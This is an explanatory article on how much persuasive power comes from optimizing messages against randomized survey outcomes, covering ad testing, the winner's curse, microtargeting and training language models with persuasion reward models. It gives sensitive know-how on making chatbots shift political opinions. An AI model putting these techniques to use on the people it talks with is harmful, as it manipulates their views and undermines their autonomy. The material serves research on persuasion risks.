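# How much persuasive power can be gained by optimizing text against randomized opinion outcomes

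## What does it mean to optimize text against randomized opinion outcomes?

Optimizing text against randomized opinion outcomes means running survey experiments to find out which messages change people's opinions, and using the results to pick better messages or train a language model to write them. A language model is a program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Developers already adjust these models toward replies that people like. Here the goal is to change opinions, which is measured by comparing people who saw a message with similar people who didn't. Political campaigns in the United States have done this without language models for about a decade, by testing advertisements on survey respondents before paying to broadcast them.

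### A randomized survey experiment

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a short text in favor of free bus travel changes opinion. The researcher asks 2,000 people how far they agree that bus travel should be free, on a scale from 0 to 100. A computer then randomly assigns 1,000 of them to read the text and the other 1,000, the control group, to read something unrelated. Everyone answers the question again. Both groups averaged 50 at the start. Afterwards, the group that read the bus text averages 54 and the control group averages 51.

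The persuasive effect is the difference between the two groups' later averages, which is 3 percentage points (pp). The readers moved by 4 points, but the control group moved by 1 point without the text, perhaps because answering the same question twice makes people reconsider. A percentage point here is one point on the opinion scale, and it equals one vote in a hundred only when the question is about voting.

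A different random split of the same 2,000 people would have given a slightly different answer, and the standard error measures the typical size of that variation. If opinions within each group have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 25 points, the standard error is √(25²/1,000 + 25²/1,000), or about 1.1 pp. The usual 95% interval extends two standard errors either side of the 3 pp estimate, from 0.8 to 5.2 pp, so the text probably works, but its strength is still quite uncertain. Most of the spread in opinion existed before anyone read anything, so adjusting for people's earlier answers might cut the unexplained part to 15 points and the standard error to about 0.7 pp. Further precision is expensive, because halving the standard error takes four times as many people. To compare results across different scales, researchers divide the effect by the ordinary spread of opinion, which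 here gives 3/25, or 0.12 standard deviations.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, used this design with 76,977 British adults, but most participants talked with a language model instead of reading a text. Random assignment keeps the groups comparable only if people stay in the survey. If a message annoys its opponents so much that they quit, the average opinion of those who remain will overstate its effect. In this study, between 1.7% and 3.5% of participants dropped out after assignment, and there was some sign that the rate differed between conditions. The main results held when the researchers filled in each missing answer with that person's earlier opinion.

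### Why chance has to decide who reads what

People choose what they read on the internet, so their reactions to a text are a poor measure of its effect on them. Most people who open an article in favor of free buses already wanted free buses, and their approval reveals little about whether the article changed their minds. Statisticians call this problem confounding. Collecting texts and reactions from the internet and training a model on the most successful texts would be much cheaper than running a randomized experiment, but the model would learn from confounded data. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) gives a clearer example. People who use hate speech are more likely to engage with hateful posts and to rate them well, so a model that learns from those ratings will treat some hateful text as good text.

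Let g(x) be the average answer a whole population would give if everyone read text x. Observational data give the average answer among people who happened to read x, which can differ from g(x). Random assignment makes the two agree, apart from sampling error, because nothing about a person influences which text they get. Lin and colleagues set out to maximize a language model's value, defined as the average of g(x) over the texts it tends to write.

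Lin and colleagues also show how to use an experiment on one set of texts to train a model that would produce texts at different rates than the experiment did. They weight each recorded answer by the probability that the new model would write the text the respondent read, divided by the probability that the experiment showed it, so an answer counts double if the new model would produce its text twice as often. The method requires that the experiment had some chance of showing every text the new model might write. They expect this condition to cause little trouble in practice, but it is harder to assume when the aim is to write something more persuasive than any text in the experiment.

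Random assignment can show that a text changed opinion, but not which part of the text did so. Ben-Michael and Branson (2026), in *AI-assisted design and analysis of experiments with unstructured treatments*, use the example of profanity: posts with swearing may also differ from other posts in topic, so a simple comparison mixes the effects of swearing and topic. A campaign that only wants to run its best advertisement can ignore this problem, but anyone writing new texts on new subjects has to guess which features of the most persuasive earlier texts to carry over.

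### The optimization loop

Optimizing text against randomized opinion outcomes means using experimental results to choose or improve messages. People or a language model write candidate texts, respondents are randomly assigned texts to read, and a survey measures their opinions. The results determine which texts are kept or how the model is changed, and the process can then repeat with new candidates. There are four main ways to use the results.

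The simplest method is to keep only the message with the largest measured effect. Campaigns that hire the American testing company Swayable can do this with video advertisements, as Hewitt, Broockman and colleagues (2024) describe in *How Experiments Help Campaigns Persuade Voters*. Respondents watch either one of the campaign's ads or a placebo, such as a public service video about texting while driving, and the campaign can then use its airtime for the ad that did best.

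A tester can also shift respondents toward the leading messages while the data are still arriving. Offer-Westort, Coppock and Green (2021), in *Adaptive Experimental Design*, explain the most common procedure, Thompson sampling. All messages start with equal shares of respondents. After each batch, the researcher uses the data so far to calculate the probability that each message is the best one, and assigns the next batch in those proportions. If message A has a 60% chance of being best, B 30% and C 10%, then about 60 of the next 100 people see A. Fewer respondents see weak messages, but a message that leads early may do so by luck and take respondents from a better one. The averages are also biased, because a message with an unlucky start is shown to few further people, so its low score is less likely to be corrected. And a control group usually scores low, so the procedure assigns it few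 people, which makes the estimate of the persuasive effect imprecise. Offer-Westort and colleagues fix this last problem with a version that keeps the control group about as large as the group seeing the leading message.

Adaptive assignment can also mislead when opinion drifts during the test. EGAP's *10 Things to Know About Adaptive Experimental Design* points out that if success rates rise over time, the leading option gets most of its respondents when rates are high and looks better than it is. For some purposes, equal shares work better. In *Contextual Bandits in a Survey Experiment on Charitable Giving* (2022), data from uniform assignment produced better rules for matching options to people than data from standard adaptive methods, which risk discarding good options too early.

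The remaining two uses involve training. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train an existing language model further on chosen examples so that its output resembles them. Hackenburg and colleagues chose about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from their first study and trained models to imitate them. The other use is to train a reward model, which predicts a score, in this case how much a reply will change someone's opinion. Hackenburg and colleagues trained one on 56,283 conversations. At each turn another model drafted 12 candidate replies (20 in a later study), and the system sent the one with the highest predicted effect, a procedure known as best-of-k selection. Developers can also use the predicted score to train the model that writes the replies. In the British experiments, best-of-k selection with the reward model made open-source models more persuasive, while supervised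 fine-tuning made no detectable difference.

Keeping the best message yields one fixed text on one subject, and the reader cannot reply to it. A trained model can in principle remain more persuasive on subjects that nobody tested, and in conversations where each reply depends on what the person has just written. But the training data is noisier. Thousands of people can read the same advertisement, while each conversation in a training set has a single participant, whose opinion might have shifted by several points anyway.

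### What counts as an opinion outcome

Several measures that are easier to collect can be mistaken for opinion change. One is to ask people how persuasive a text seems. Imai and Nakamura (2026), in *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, reanalyze an experiment of this kind, in which 3,317 participants saw pairs of opposing political arguments and said which was more persuasive, for a total of 13,268 comparisons. The experiment assigned the arguments at random, but its outcome is a judgment about the arguments, and a participant can easily admire an argument without changing their opinion. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* likewise notes that favorable views of a message and its power to persuade often go together, but that making people view a message more favorably does not necessarily change their attitudes.

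Campaign professionals did no better than laypeople at predicting the effects of 172 messages on 21 issues, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).

Clicks and upvotes raise the problem of self-selection again. Even where a platform shows texts at random, a click measures interest rather than a change in opinion. A person may click on a headline because it is outrageous.

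The cheapest way to judge a text's persuasiveness is to ask a language model. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (Chen, Chen and Li, 2026) tested eight models on a Reddit forum where people post an opinion, invite challenges, and mark the replies that changed their view. Each model played the original poster and separately judged the replies in 3,016 pairs, each with one successful and one unsuccessful reply. Agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.079 to 0.178 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The models were wrong on 41% to 46% of judgements, compared with 50% for a coin toss. People tended to reward replies that brought in new material, while the models favored replies that stayed close to the original post. Forum users who ask for a challenge are an unusual group, and their marks are not randomized opinion outcomes, so the exact figures may not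 carry over to a survey panel. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that a model's opinion of a text can replace measuring its effect on people.

### Three quantities and two claims

How much the loop can gain depends first on how much the candidate texts differ in persuasiveness. Let μ be the candidates' average persuasive effect and τ the standard deviation of their true effects, excluding sampling noise. If every text moves opinion by exactly 3 pp, τ is zero and testing cannot find a better text. If μ is still 3 pp but τ is 1 pp, a text one standard deviation above average moves opinion by 4 pp, so choosing it yields a selection gain of 1 pp over an average text. Hewitt and colleagues show that the benefit of testing campaign ads grows with this spread.

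The size of the standard error matters relative to τ. If each text has its own experiment with the standard error of 1.1 pp from the bus example, and τ is 1 pp, more than half of the variance in the measured effects is noise. The top-scoring text then probably got there partly by luck, so its true effect will tend to be smaller than its score (the winner's curse).

The last quantity is how much of the gain persists over time and outside the survey. Suppose a message has a selection gain of 2 pp in a survey, and 40% of that remains a month later. If people who see the message in ordinary life respond half as strongly as paid survey respondents, the lasting gain outside the survey is 0.4 pp.

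Optimization could make opinion change stronger, more durable, or both. Suppose an ordinary message moves opinion by 4 pp and an optimized one by 6 pp, and both keep 40% of their effect after a month. The optimized message is still ahead, by 2.4 pp to 1.6 pp, but only because its immediate effect was larger. To be more durable, it would have to keep a larger share of its immediate effect at the later survey. Hackenburg and colleagues found that 36% to 42% of the immediate effect of conversations with GPT-4o remained after a month, but that model had no special training for persuasion, so the result doesn't show whether optimization raises the share. There is no obvious reason to expect that it would, because the usual optimization loop scores texts on answers people give minutes after reading, and a text whose effect vanishes overnight scores as well as one whose effect lasts.

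### The scale of ordinary persuasion

The most useful benchmark comes from the 2016 American presidential election. In *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 professionally made campaign ads in 59 experiments on 34,000 people, over 29 weeks between March and Election Day. Each week, a new representative sample of 1,000 or 2,000 Americans watched campaign ads or a placebo ad for car insurance, then rated the candidates and said how they intended to vote.

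On average, an ad moved its target candidate's rating 0.049 points in the intended direction on a 1–5 scale (standard error 0.020), or about 1.2 pp on a 0–100 scale. The average effect on vote intention was 0.7 pp with a standard error just as large, so it could easily be zero. The researchers estimated the spread of true effects across ads at 0.07 rating points and 2 pp of vote intention, but their tests could not rule out that all the ads worked equally well.

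In one of the 59 comparisons, an ad in October appeared to move favorability by more than half a point, ten times the average. If the estimated spread of true effects is anywhere near right, a true effect that large would be more than six standard deviations above the mean, so most of the apparent effect must be luck. A campaign that took the result at face value would have expected a large effect from what was probably a fairly normal ad.

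These figures describe the effect of one additional ad in a race already full of ads. Coppock and colleagues did not measure the effect of a whole advertising campaign, and they note that even small effects could decide a close election. Presidential candidates in a general election are also about the hardest subject on which to change people's opinions. The conversations in the British experiments shifted opinion on policy issues by 9.4 pp in the average condition. The topics, countries and survey questions all differ from those in the ad studies, so this result does not show that a chatbot is eight times as persuasive as a television ad. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) criticizes earlier work for comparing the effects of language models with ad effects from other people's experiments, and compares the two directly.

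## How much is gained by testing many messages and keeping the best?

The 49 ads that Coppock and colleagues tested were too few to settle whether some ads really work better than others. Hewitt and colleagues had far more evidence, from 146 experiments that 51 campaigns ran through Swayable in 2018 and 2020. These experiments tested 617 video ads on over 500,000 respondents. Every ad either promoted a Democratic candidate or attacked a Republican one. Campaigns normally keep such results private, and may publish one because it is flattering. Swayable instead gave the researchers its complete archive of experiments on ads of this kind, including those that found no effect.

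### How much campaign ads differ

Respondents rated how likely they were to vote for a candidate from 0 to 10, and Hewitt and colleagues rescaled the answers to 0–100. The average ad moved this rating by 2.3 pp in the 2018 downballot races (those for offices below the presidency), 1.2 pp in the 2020 downballot races and 0.8 pp in the 2020 presidential race. The spread of true effects, τ, was 1.5, 0.5 and 0.3 pp respectively.

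The measured effects varied more than this, because each came from a limited number of people. Meta-analysis, the statistical pooling of many experiments, estimates the real variation by subtracting the noise. The number of respondents determines how much the results would vary if all the ads were equally persuasive, and any variation beyond that comes from the ads. Suppose the measured effects of a few hundred ads have a standard deviation of 0.70 pp, and each has a standard error of 0.63 pp. Variances add, so the true variance is 0.70² − 0.63², or about 0.09, and τ is its square root, 0.3 pp. A campaign with five ads can't learn much from this calculation, because five results can easily be close together or far apart by chance.

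Hewitt and colleagues also had to account for all the ads in an experiment sharing one placebo group, since an unusual placebo group shifts all their scores together. They checked their procedure on simulated ads with identical effects. It wrongly detected differences about 5% of the time, as expected of a sound test at the usual significance threshold.

The 2018 surveys give a less reliable estimate of the ads' average effect than of how much the effects varied between ads. Some of the surveys let people answer "no opinion", and people who had watched the placebo gave that answer more often, probably because they had never heard of the candidate. Dropping those answers may bias the estimated effect of every ad in an experiment, but by about the same amount, so the differences between ads are largely unaffected. Unfamiliar candidates may also partly explain why ads had larger effects in 2018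 than in the 2020 presidential race, where nearly everyone already had a view of Donald Trump.

On average, the standard deviation of effects across ads (τ) was about 0.51 times the mean effect (μ). If effects follow a bell curve, roughly one ad in six is at least 51% more persuasive than the average ad, and one in six is at least 51% less persuasive. These differences are small in absolute terms. Even the 2018 spread of 1.5 percentage points is only 0.03 standard deviations of vote choice.

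The ratio is not always a good guide to the value of testing. Hewitt and colleagues mention an analysis of 4,964 website experiments in which the average design change had almost no effect (−0.001 standard deviations), but the effects had a spread of 0.043. A company could have gained quite a lot by testing changes and keeping the good ones, even though adopting changes at random would have gained it almost nothing on average.

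### Picking winners without a test

A campaign wouldn't need experiments if it could recognize a good ad by watching it. Hewitt and colleagues had research assistants code the ads for features that academics or campaign consultants consider important, including tone, the messenger's gender and party, appeals to anger or enthusiasm, use of facts, production quality and explicit requests to vote. Then they checked whether ads with each feature had larger effects.

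A pattern held across elections in one of the 39 cases where one could have. In both sets of 2020 races, ads that the coders considered pushier raised candidates' favorability ratings more. This pattern did not hold for vote choice, and the coders often disagreed about which ads were pushy.

Together, the main features explained between 0% and 32% of the variation in effects on vote choice, depending on the election. Features that predicted success in 2018 failed to do so in 2020, which limits how useful even the higher figure is for choosing future ads. They may have failed because an ad's effect depends on what else voters are hearing. For example, an ad about a candidate's experience could work differently once an opponent has attacked that experience. The archive contains only ads that a campaign thought were worth producing, so theories of advertising may be better at ruling out terrible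 ideas than these results suggest.

People are also poor at predicting which messages will persuade. Campaign professionals do no better than laypeople, and Grow Progress' *How Well Do Political Practitioners Actually Persuade the Public?* quotes researchers as finding that both "perform barely better than chance." Grow Progress has an interest in this conclusion because it sells message testing, but the archive also supports it.

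Testing ads early helps only if the best ones still outperform the others later in the campaign. Hewitt and colleagues give two reasons to think they do. Coppock and colleagues tested seven of their ads at several points in the 2016 campaign and found similar effects each time. In a reanalysis of studies that retested policy ads after six months, the ads that did better in the first test tended to do better in the second.

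### The selection gain

Suppose a campaign tests k ads on equal numbers of people. Each ad's score is its true effect plus an error. If the true effects have a standard deviation of τ and the errors have a standard deviation of s, the scores have a standard deviation of √(τ² + s²).

The highest of several random draws usually lies well above the average. For a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, the expected highest of k draws, m(k), is 1.54 for k = 10, 1.87 for k = 20 and 2.51 for k = 100. The winning ad's score therefore lies about m(k) × √(τ² + s²) above μ.

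Only part of this lead is real. Differences in true effects account for a fraction τ²/(τ² + s²) of the variance in the scores, and on average the same fraction of the winner's lead reflects a better ad. Multiplying the lead by this fraction gives the selection gain:

selection gain = τ × ρ × m(k), where ρ = τ/√(τ² + s²)

Here ρ is the correlation between the ads' scores and their true effects. It equals 1 if measurement is perfect and approaches 0 as noise grows relative to the differences between ads.

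In the 2020 presidential race, μ was 0.8 pp and τ was 0.3 pp. If a campaign had 20 ads whose true effects followed a bell curve, and measured them perfectly, the selection gain would be 0.3 × 1.87, or 0.56 pp. The best ad would move opinion by 1.36 pp, 70% more than the average ad.

A real test is noisier. Suppose 1,000 people watch each ad, and their answers still have a standard deviation of 20 points after adjusting for their background and politics. Then s is 20/√1,000, or 0.63 pp, which is twice τ. The correlation ρ drops to 0.43 and the selection gain to 0.24 pp. The winner's true effect is 1.04 pp on average, 30% more than an average ad's, but its average score in the test is 2.1 pp. The calculation leaves out the error in the placebo group, because that error raises or lowers all 20 scores together and can't change which ad wins. A thousand people per ad is realistic, since the archive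 had about 800 respondents per ad even with the placebo groups included.

The next table shows the same calculation for all three sets of races, again assuming 20 ads, 1,000 people per ad and 20 points of remaining spread. All figures are in percentage points.

| Races | Average effect (μ) | Spread (τ) | Gain if measurement were perfect | Gain with 1,000 people per ad | Winner's score | Winner's true effect |
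|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 downballot | 2.3 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 2.6 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| 2020 downballot | 1.2 | 0.5 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 2.7 | 1.8 |
| 2020 presidential | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 2.1 | 1.0 |

In 2018, testing could have more than doubled the effect of an ad. The 2018 spread was five times that of the presidential race, but the gain is almost eleven times as large, because with a wider spread the best ads are both better and easier to identify. Few campaigns would have gained this much, because the average experiment in the archive compared only about four ads. For four ads, m(k) is 1.03, so the typical gain would be a little over half the gain shown in the table.

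The formula also assumes that the ads' effects follow a bell curve. If a few ads were much more persuasive than the rest, and the rest were all alike, the gain from testing many ads could be larger.

### The winner's curse

The presidential campaign in this example would believe its winning ad was worth 2.1 pp, about twice its real effect. Even when the test is run correctly, the highest score is more likely to be too high than too low, although any single ad's score is equally likely to be either.

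*Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2025) lists several fields where this problem has arisen, starting with auctions. When companies bid for something of uncertain value, such as drilling rights, the highest bidder is often the one that overestimated its value the most.

The usual correction is shrinkage, which pulls each score toward the average by the fraction of its lead that is probably noise. In the presidential example, true differences between ads account for 0.3²/(0.3² + 0.63²), or about 18%, of the variance in scores. The winner scored 1.3 pp above the average ad, so the best estimate of its real advantage is 18% of that, or 0.24 pp. A campaign needs estimates of μ and τ to make this correction and can't get them from a handful of its own ads, so the Swayable archive is useful even to campaigns that never took part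 in it.

If every ad has the same number of viewers, shrinkage doesn't change the ranking, so the campaign broadcasts the same ad and gains only a more realistic estimate of its effect. But shrinkage can change the choice when sample sizes differ. With the same μ and τ, an ad that scores 3 pp among 200 viewers has an expected true effect of about 0.9 pp, while one that scores 2 pp among 2,000 viewers has an expected true effect of about 1.2 pp.

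A campaign can also test the winning message on a new group of people and ignore the original score. The new score is noisy too, but it isn't biased upward, because luck in the first test doesn't affect it.

### More ads or more respondents

Testing more ads raises the selection gain slowly, because each new ad has to beat the best of the earlier ones. Going from 10 ads to 100 raises m(k) by only 63%, from 1.54 to 2.51, even if the campaign tests each of the 100 as thoroughly as it would have tested each of the 10.

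If the total number of respondents is fixed, testing more ads may reduce the gain from selection. Suppose the presidential campaign can pay for 20,000 respondents, not counting the placebo group. With 10 ads and 2,000 people per ad, the selection gain is 0.26 pp. It falls to 0.24 pp with 20 ads, and to 0.16 pp with 100 ads and 200 people per ad. The best number is about 10, although anything from 5 to 20 does almost as well. Shifting respondents toward the leading ads during the test, as Thompson sampling does, would get more out of the same budget, but there would still be a trade-off between testing more ads and measuring each one precisely.

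This limits what a campaign can gain from a language model that writes hundreds of candidate messages almost for free, because the campaign still has to pay for respondents to test them. Variety among the candidates would help more than quantity. With 20 ads and 1,000 people per ad, doubling τ from 0.3 to 0.6 pp more than triples the selection gain, from 0.24 to 0.77 pp. A hundred rewordings of the same argument may have a very small τ, in which case which one tests best would depend mostly on chance.

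A large experiment on flu vaccination gives an idea of what testing can do when there are many respondents. According to *A guide to megastudies*, the organizers asked roughly 100 behavioral scientists for ideas, received more than 30 designs and chose nine, which yielded 22 text messages. In fall 2020 they randomly assigned nearly 700,000 Walmart pharmacy patients to receive one of the messages or none. They measured whether patients got vaccinated, not what they thought about vaccination. All 22 messages raised the vaccination rate, by 1 to 3 percentage points according to Hewitt and colleagues.

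With about 30,000 patients per message, the standard error of each group's vaccination rate is about 0.25 points. If the messages had all been equally good, noise would have spread their rates over about 1 point, half the actual range. Working backward from the actual range suggests that τ was close to 0.5 points and that about three quarters of the winner's lead over the average message was real. This estimate is rough, but the share is much higher than the 18% in the presidential example, mostly because there were 30 times as many people per message.

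### Choosing a message for each person

All of this assumes everyone gets the same winning message. A campaign might do better with microtargeting, which means sending different messages to different people, since an argument could persuade Democrats but not Republicans.

Ben Tappin and colleagues tested the idea in 2022, and MIT News' *Study: Microtargeting works, just not the way people think* describes their results. In the first stage, over 23,000 people took part in experiments on the U.S. Citizenship Act of 2021 (an immigration bill) and a universal basic income. Some participants received only basic information about a policy, while the rest watched one of many video ads about it. The researchers used the results to train a model to predict which ad would work best on a person with given characteristics. In the second stage, they randomly divided over 5,000 people into four groups.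 One group saw the ads the model picked for them, another saw the best single ad from the first stage, a third saw random ads, and a control group got only the basic information. Because the second stage collected new answers, luck in the first stage could not inflate the second-stage results.

Ads matched to one personal characteristic, such as party, were 70% more effective than the best single ad. Using more characteristics, up to four, added nothing.

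The advantage of targeting also depended heavily on the policy. Gilbert + Tobin, an Australian law firm that reviewed the research, reports that targeted ads on immigration were more than twice as persuasive as the best single ad. If the 70% is an average over both policies, the advantage on basic income must have been much smaller. The difference may be because some arguments about immigration appeal strongly to one party but not the other, so no single ad suits both.

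Tappin and colleagues also tried choosing which issues to show each person, instead of choosing among ads on one issue. This targeting did no better than showing everyone one good ad that the researchers had tested beforehand, though both approaches clearly beat broadcasting untested ads.

### Why matching messages to people takes so much data

To match messages to people, a campaign has to estimate interactions, which are differences between groups in how much better one message works than another. Suppose 1,000 people see message A, 1,000 see message B, and their answers have a residual standard deviation of 20 points. The standard error of the difference between the messages is 0.9 pp. To test whether A's advantage is larger among Democrats than among Republicans, a researcher has to estimate it in each party, with half as many people, and subtract one estimate from the other. Each estimate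 has a standard error of about 1.3 pp, and the difference between them has a standard error of 1.8 pp.

The standard error has doubled, so restoring the original precision takes four times as many people. If the interaction is also half as large as the overall difference between the messages, detecting it as reliably as that difference takes 16 times as many.

The same problem reduces the selection gain. In the presidential campaign example with 20 ads and 1,000 people per ad, suppose the audience is split into two equal groups, and each ad typically works 0.15 pp better than its overall effect in one group and 0.15 pp worse in the other. With perfect measurement, picking a separate winner for each group would gain 0.63 pp, compared with 0.56 pp for a single winner. With realistic noise, separate winners gain only 0.22 pp, less than the 0.24 pp from a single winner, because the campaign chooses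 each winner using half the data. Combining the overall scores with heavily shrunken group differences adds less than 0.01 pp.

Dividing people by more characteristics makes the estimates noisier. Four characteristics with two values each produce 16 groups, and with 20 ads that makes 320 combinations. With 20,000 participants, each combination has about 60 people, and the standard error of each average is roughly 2.5 pp. This may be why the extra characteristics didn't help Tappin and colleagues, although it's also possible that people who share a party don't differ much in which ads persuade them.

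Microtargeting can also make the winner's curse much worse, because the model picks a separate winner for each kind of person. Bastani and colleagues showed this with the flu messages. They trained a model on about 475,000 of the patients to predict from characteristics such as age, gender, past vaccinations and high blood pressure how likely each patient was to get vaccinated by the end of October after receiving each message. The model predicted that sending each patient the message most likely to get them vaccinated would increase the vaccination rate by 20%, compared with assigning messages at random. When the researchers evaluated this rule on about 203,000 other patients, the increase was only 3.5% and was not statistically significant.

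Part of the problem was that the evaluation could use few of those patients. It reweighted the results of the original experiment, so a patient counted only if they had been randomly assigned the message the rule would have picked. This was true of about one patient in 22, or roughly 9,000 out of 203,000.

Bastani and colleagues therefore propose a method, inference-aware policy optimization, that accounts for the later evaluation when choosing the rule. The rule can assign probabilities to several messages instead of always sending a patient the one with the highest prediction. It departs further from random assignment where the model predicts large and reliable differences than where outcomes are noisy. More of the original patients then count toward the evaluation, so the estimate is more precise.

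One version of this rule also produced an increase of about 3.5%, but this time it was statistically significant at the 95% level. A more cautious version produced half that increase, significant at the 99% level. Bastani and colleagues conclude that the rule works mainly by dropping bad messages, which is easier than finding the best one for each person.

Their model was still much too optimistic about the new rules. In another test, they simulated placing refugees in different locations, with each refugee expected to do equally well anywhere. Matching therefore could not improve anything, but the model again predicted large gains. Someone selling a microtargeting system could produce impressive forecasts in this way without being dishonest, and only a test on new people would show that the forecasts were wrong.

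### Messages written for one reader

A language model can write a new message for each reader instead of choosing from a fixed set. It might have learned in training which arguments suit which kinds of people, and then it would not need thousands of survey answers to estimate how a message's effect varies between them.

Tailoring messages to the reader has not helped much so far. In *Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models* (2023), messages that GPT-4 tailored to the reader moved opinion by 4.83 percentage points, compared with 6.20 for untailored messages, a difference that could easily be due to chance (P = 0.226). Over 8,000 people took part, and the model could use up to ten facts about them, including age, occupation and party, as Gilbert + Tobin describe. Messages tailored to the wrong characteristics were only about half as effective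 as the generic message.

*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* also found that AI-written messages shifted attitudes by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points, and that customizing them had no demonstrable advantage over a single generic message. The LSE Impact Blog (2025) reports that very finely targeted messages about climate policy were not uniquely persuasive.

Two studies are more favorable to microtargeting, but both have weaknesses. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* found small, consistent benefits from matching ads to readers' personalities in four studies. However, it measured how persuasive people said the ads were, not whether their opinions changed. Harukawa (2021) used an algorithm to choose among five ads attacking Joe Biden. The algorithm had no significant effect on average, but in one subgroup it reduced the intention to vote for Biden by 7.1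 percentage points compared with a random ad. A subgroup effect that large deserves a second test, because looking through several subgroups for a big effect can also turn up one that is large by chance.

The most precise estimate of the gain from personalization comes from the British conversation experiments, where Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing the model's arguments. They put the person's initial opinion and reasons for it into the model's instructions, fine-tuned models on conversations labeled with personal information, and gave the same kind of information to the reward model that chose the replies. Averaged over all methods and studies, personalization added 0.43 pp (95% interval 0.22 to 0.64 pp), or about 5% of the average effect of 9.4 pp. No method added more than 1 pp in any study.

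This may be partly because a conversation is already personal. People tell the model what they object to, and it can respond to that objection without knowing their age or how they vote.

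## How much is gained by training a language model on measured opinion change?

Training on measured opinion change can increase persuasion far more than personalization does, but the gain depends on the model. In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues added 2.3 percentage points to the persuasive effect of open-source models (which anyone can download and modify) by using a reward model to select their replies. The same method added only about 0.6 points to commercial models such as GPT-4o.

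The evidence comes from three studies run between December 2024 and May 2025. The first tested ordinary models and supplied the training data, the second tested supervised fine-tuning and the reward model, and the third tested the reward model again on commercial models. In each study, people rated a policy on three questions with 0–100 scales, talked with a model for two to ten turns, and then answered the questions again. The average conversation about politics had seven turns and took nine minutes. People in the control group mostly talked with a chatbot about something harmless, such as cats or dogs.

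The total of 76,977 participants counts people once for each study they joined. There were 42,357 different people, so roughly three quarters of the places in the last two studies went to people who had taken part before. These people had already talked with a persuasive chatbot and then read an explanation of the research, which may have made them warier. But the studies still randomly assigned people to a trained or untrained model, so the comparison is fair.

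### Imitating persuasive conversations

To collect examples of good persuasion for supervised fine-tuning, the researchers first discarded conversations with six weaker models, which on average had persuaded people less than a single written message from GPT-4o. Then they predicted each remaining person's final opinion from their initial opinion, the issue, their age, their politics and similar facts. They kept the quarter of conversations in which the final opinion most exceeded the prediction. They trained on 9,270 of the resulting 10,302 conversations and used the rest to check the result.

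This procedure is weak because one person's answers reveal very little about the quality of one conversation. Judging by the study's standard errors, people's final opinions still had a standard deviation of about 15 points after adjusting for their initial ones. If the conversations' true effects had a standard deviation of 2 pp, which is a guess, the top quarter would exceed their predictions by 19 points on average, but their true effects would be only about 0.3 pp above the average conversation's. Nearly all of the apparent success would come from people who were unusually easy to persuade, or who happened to move the slider further the second time. This is the same winner's curse as before, but with one respondent per message instead of a thousand.

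A model that imitated these conversations perfectly would gain about 0.3 pp under this assumption. The measured gain was 0.26 pp, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.69 pp. The match is partly luck, since the 2 pp was a guess, but it shows that fine-tuning could fail even if imitation is a sound method. The examples may have been little better than average.

### Scoring replies with a reward model

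To build the reward model, the researchers trained a copy of GPT-4o on 56,283 conversations from the first study, cutting each one off at every turn. From each partial conversation, the model learned to predict how far the person's opinion would have moved by the end. It also learned to predict whether the person would give the latest message a thumbs-up, what they would write next, and how they would rate the conversation. The researchers used only the opinion prediction to choose replies. They added the other tasks to keep the model from memorizing noise in the opinion data.

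For best-of-k selection, the second study used 12 drafts per turn and the third used 20.

A reward model has some advantages over imitation when the data is this noisy. It learns from failed conversations as well as successful ones, and from how far each opinion moved, not just whether the conversation ranked in the top quarter. If a certain kind of reply tends to precede slightly larger opinion shifts, the model can detect the pattern across thousands of conversations, even though no single conversation is enough to establish it. It also has a chance to improve the conversation at every turn.

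### Results for each model

The second study tested every combination of the two methods on two models from Meta, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-405B. They have 8 billion and 405 billion parameters, the values that training adjusts, and the smaller one can run on a laptop. Across both models, the reward model added 2.32 pp (95% interval 1.89 to 2.75 pp) to an average effect of 7.3 pp, an increase of about 32%. Combining it with fine-tuning was no better than using it alone.

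The next table shows how each model did with and without the reward model. All effects are in percentage points, compared with the control group.

| Model | Study | Without reward model | With reward model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2 | 5.93 | 8.97 | +3.04 |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 2 | 7.64 | 9.76 | +2.12 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2 | 8.38 | 8.09 | −0.29 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 2 | 8.55 | 8.40 | −0.15 |
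| GPT-4.5 | 2 | 11.44 | 11.50 | +0.06 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 3 | 8.62 | 8.89 | +0.27 |
| Grok-3 | 3 | 9.05 | 9.66 | +0.61 |
| GPT-4.5 | 3 | 10.51 | 11.78 | +1.27 |
| GPT-4o (March 2025) | 3 | 11.76 | 12.74 | +0.98 |

The study's abstract gives a higher figure, saying that training increased persuasiveness "by as much as 51%". That is the increase from 5.93 to 8.97 in the first row of the table, the largest gain listed, and it was for the weakest model. The larger Llama model gained 28%. The difference between the two gains could be due to chance, so the pooled 32% is a better guide to the method's effect on open-source models. The average gain for commercial models was about 6%. Hackenburg and colleagues reported the same training results in their July 2025 preprint and in the manuscript that *Science* published that December.

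The small Llama model was about as persuasive as the August 2024 version of GPT-4o when a reward model, a specially trained copy of GPT-4o, chose its replies. In University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025), Hackenburg says this shows that fine-tuning can make very small, widely available models as persuasive as massive commercial ones. The small model did match the older GPT-4o, but GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were still well ahead. Without the reward model, fine-tuning the small model on persuasive conversations only raised its effect from 5.93 to 6.72 pp, a difference that could be chance. Running the whole system on a laptop would also require a small reward model, which the experiments did not test.

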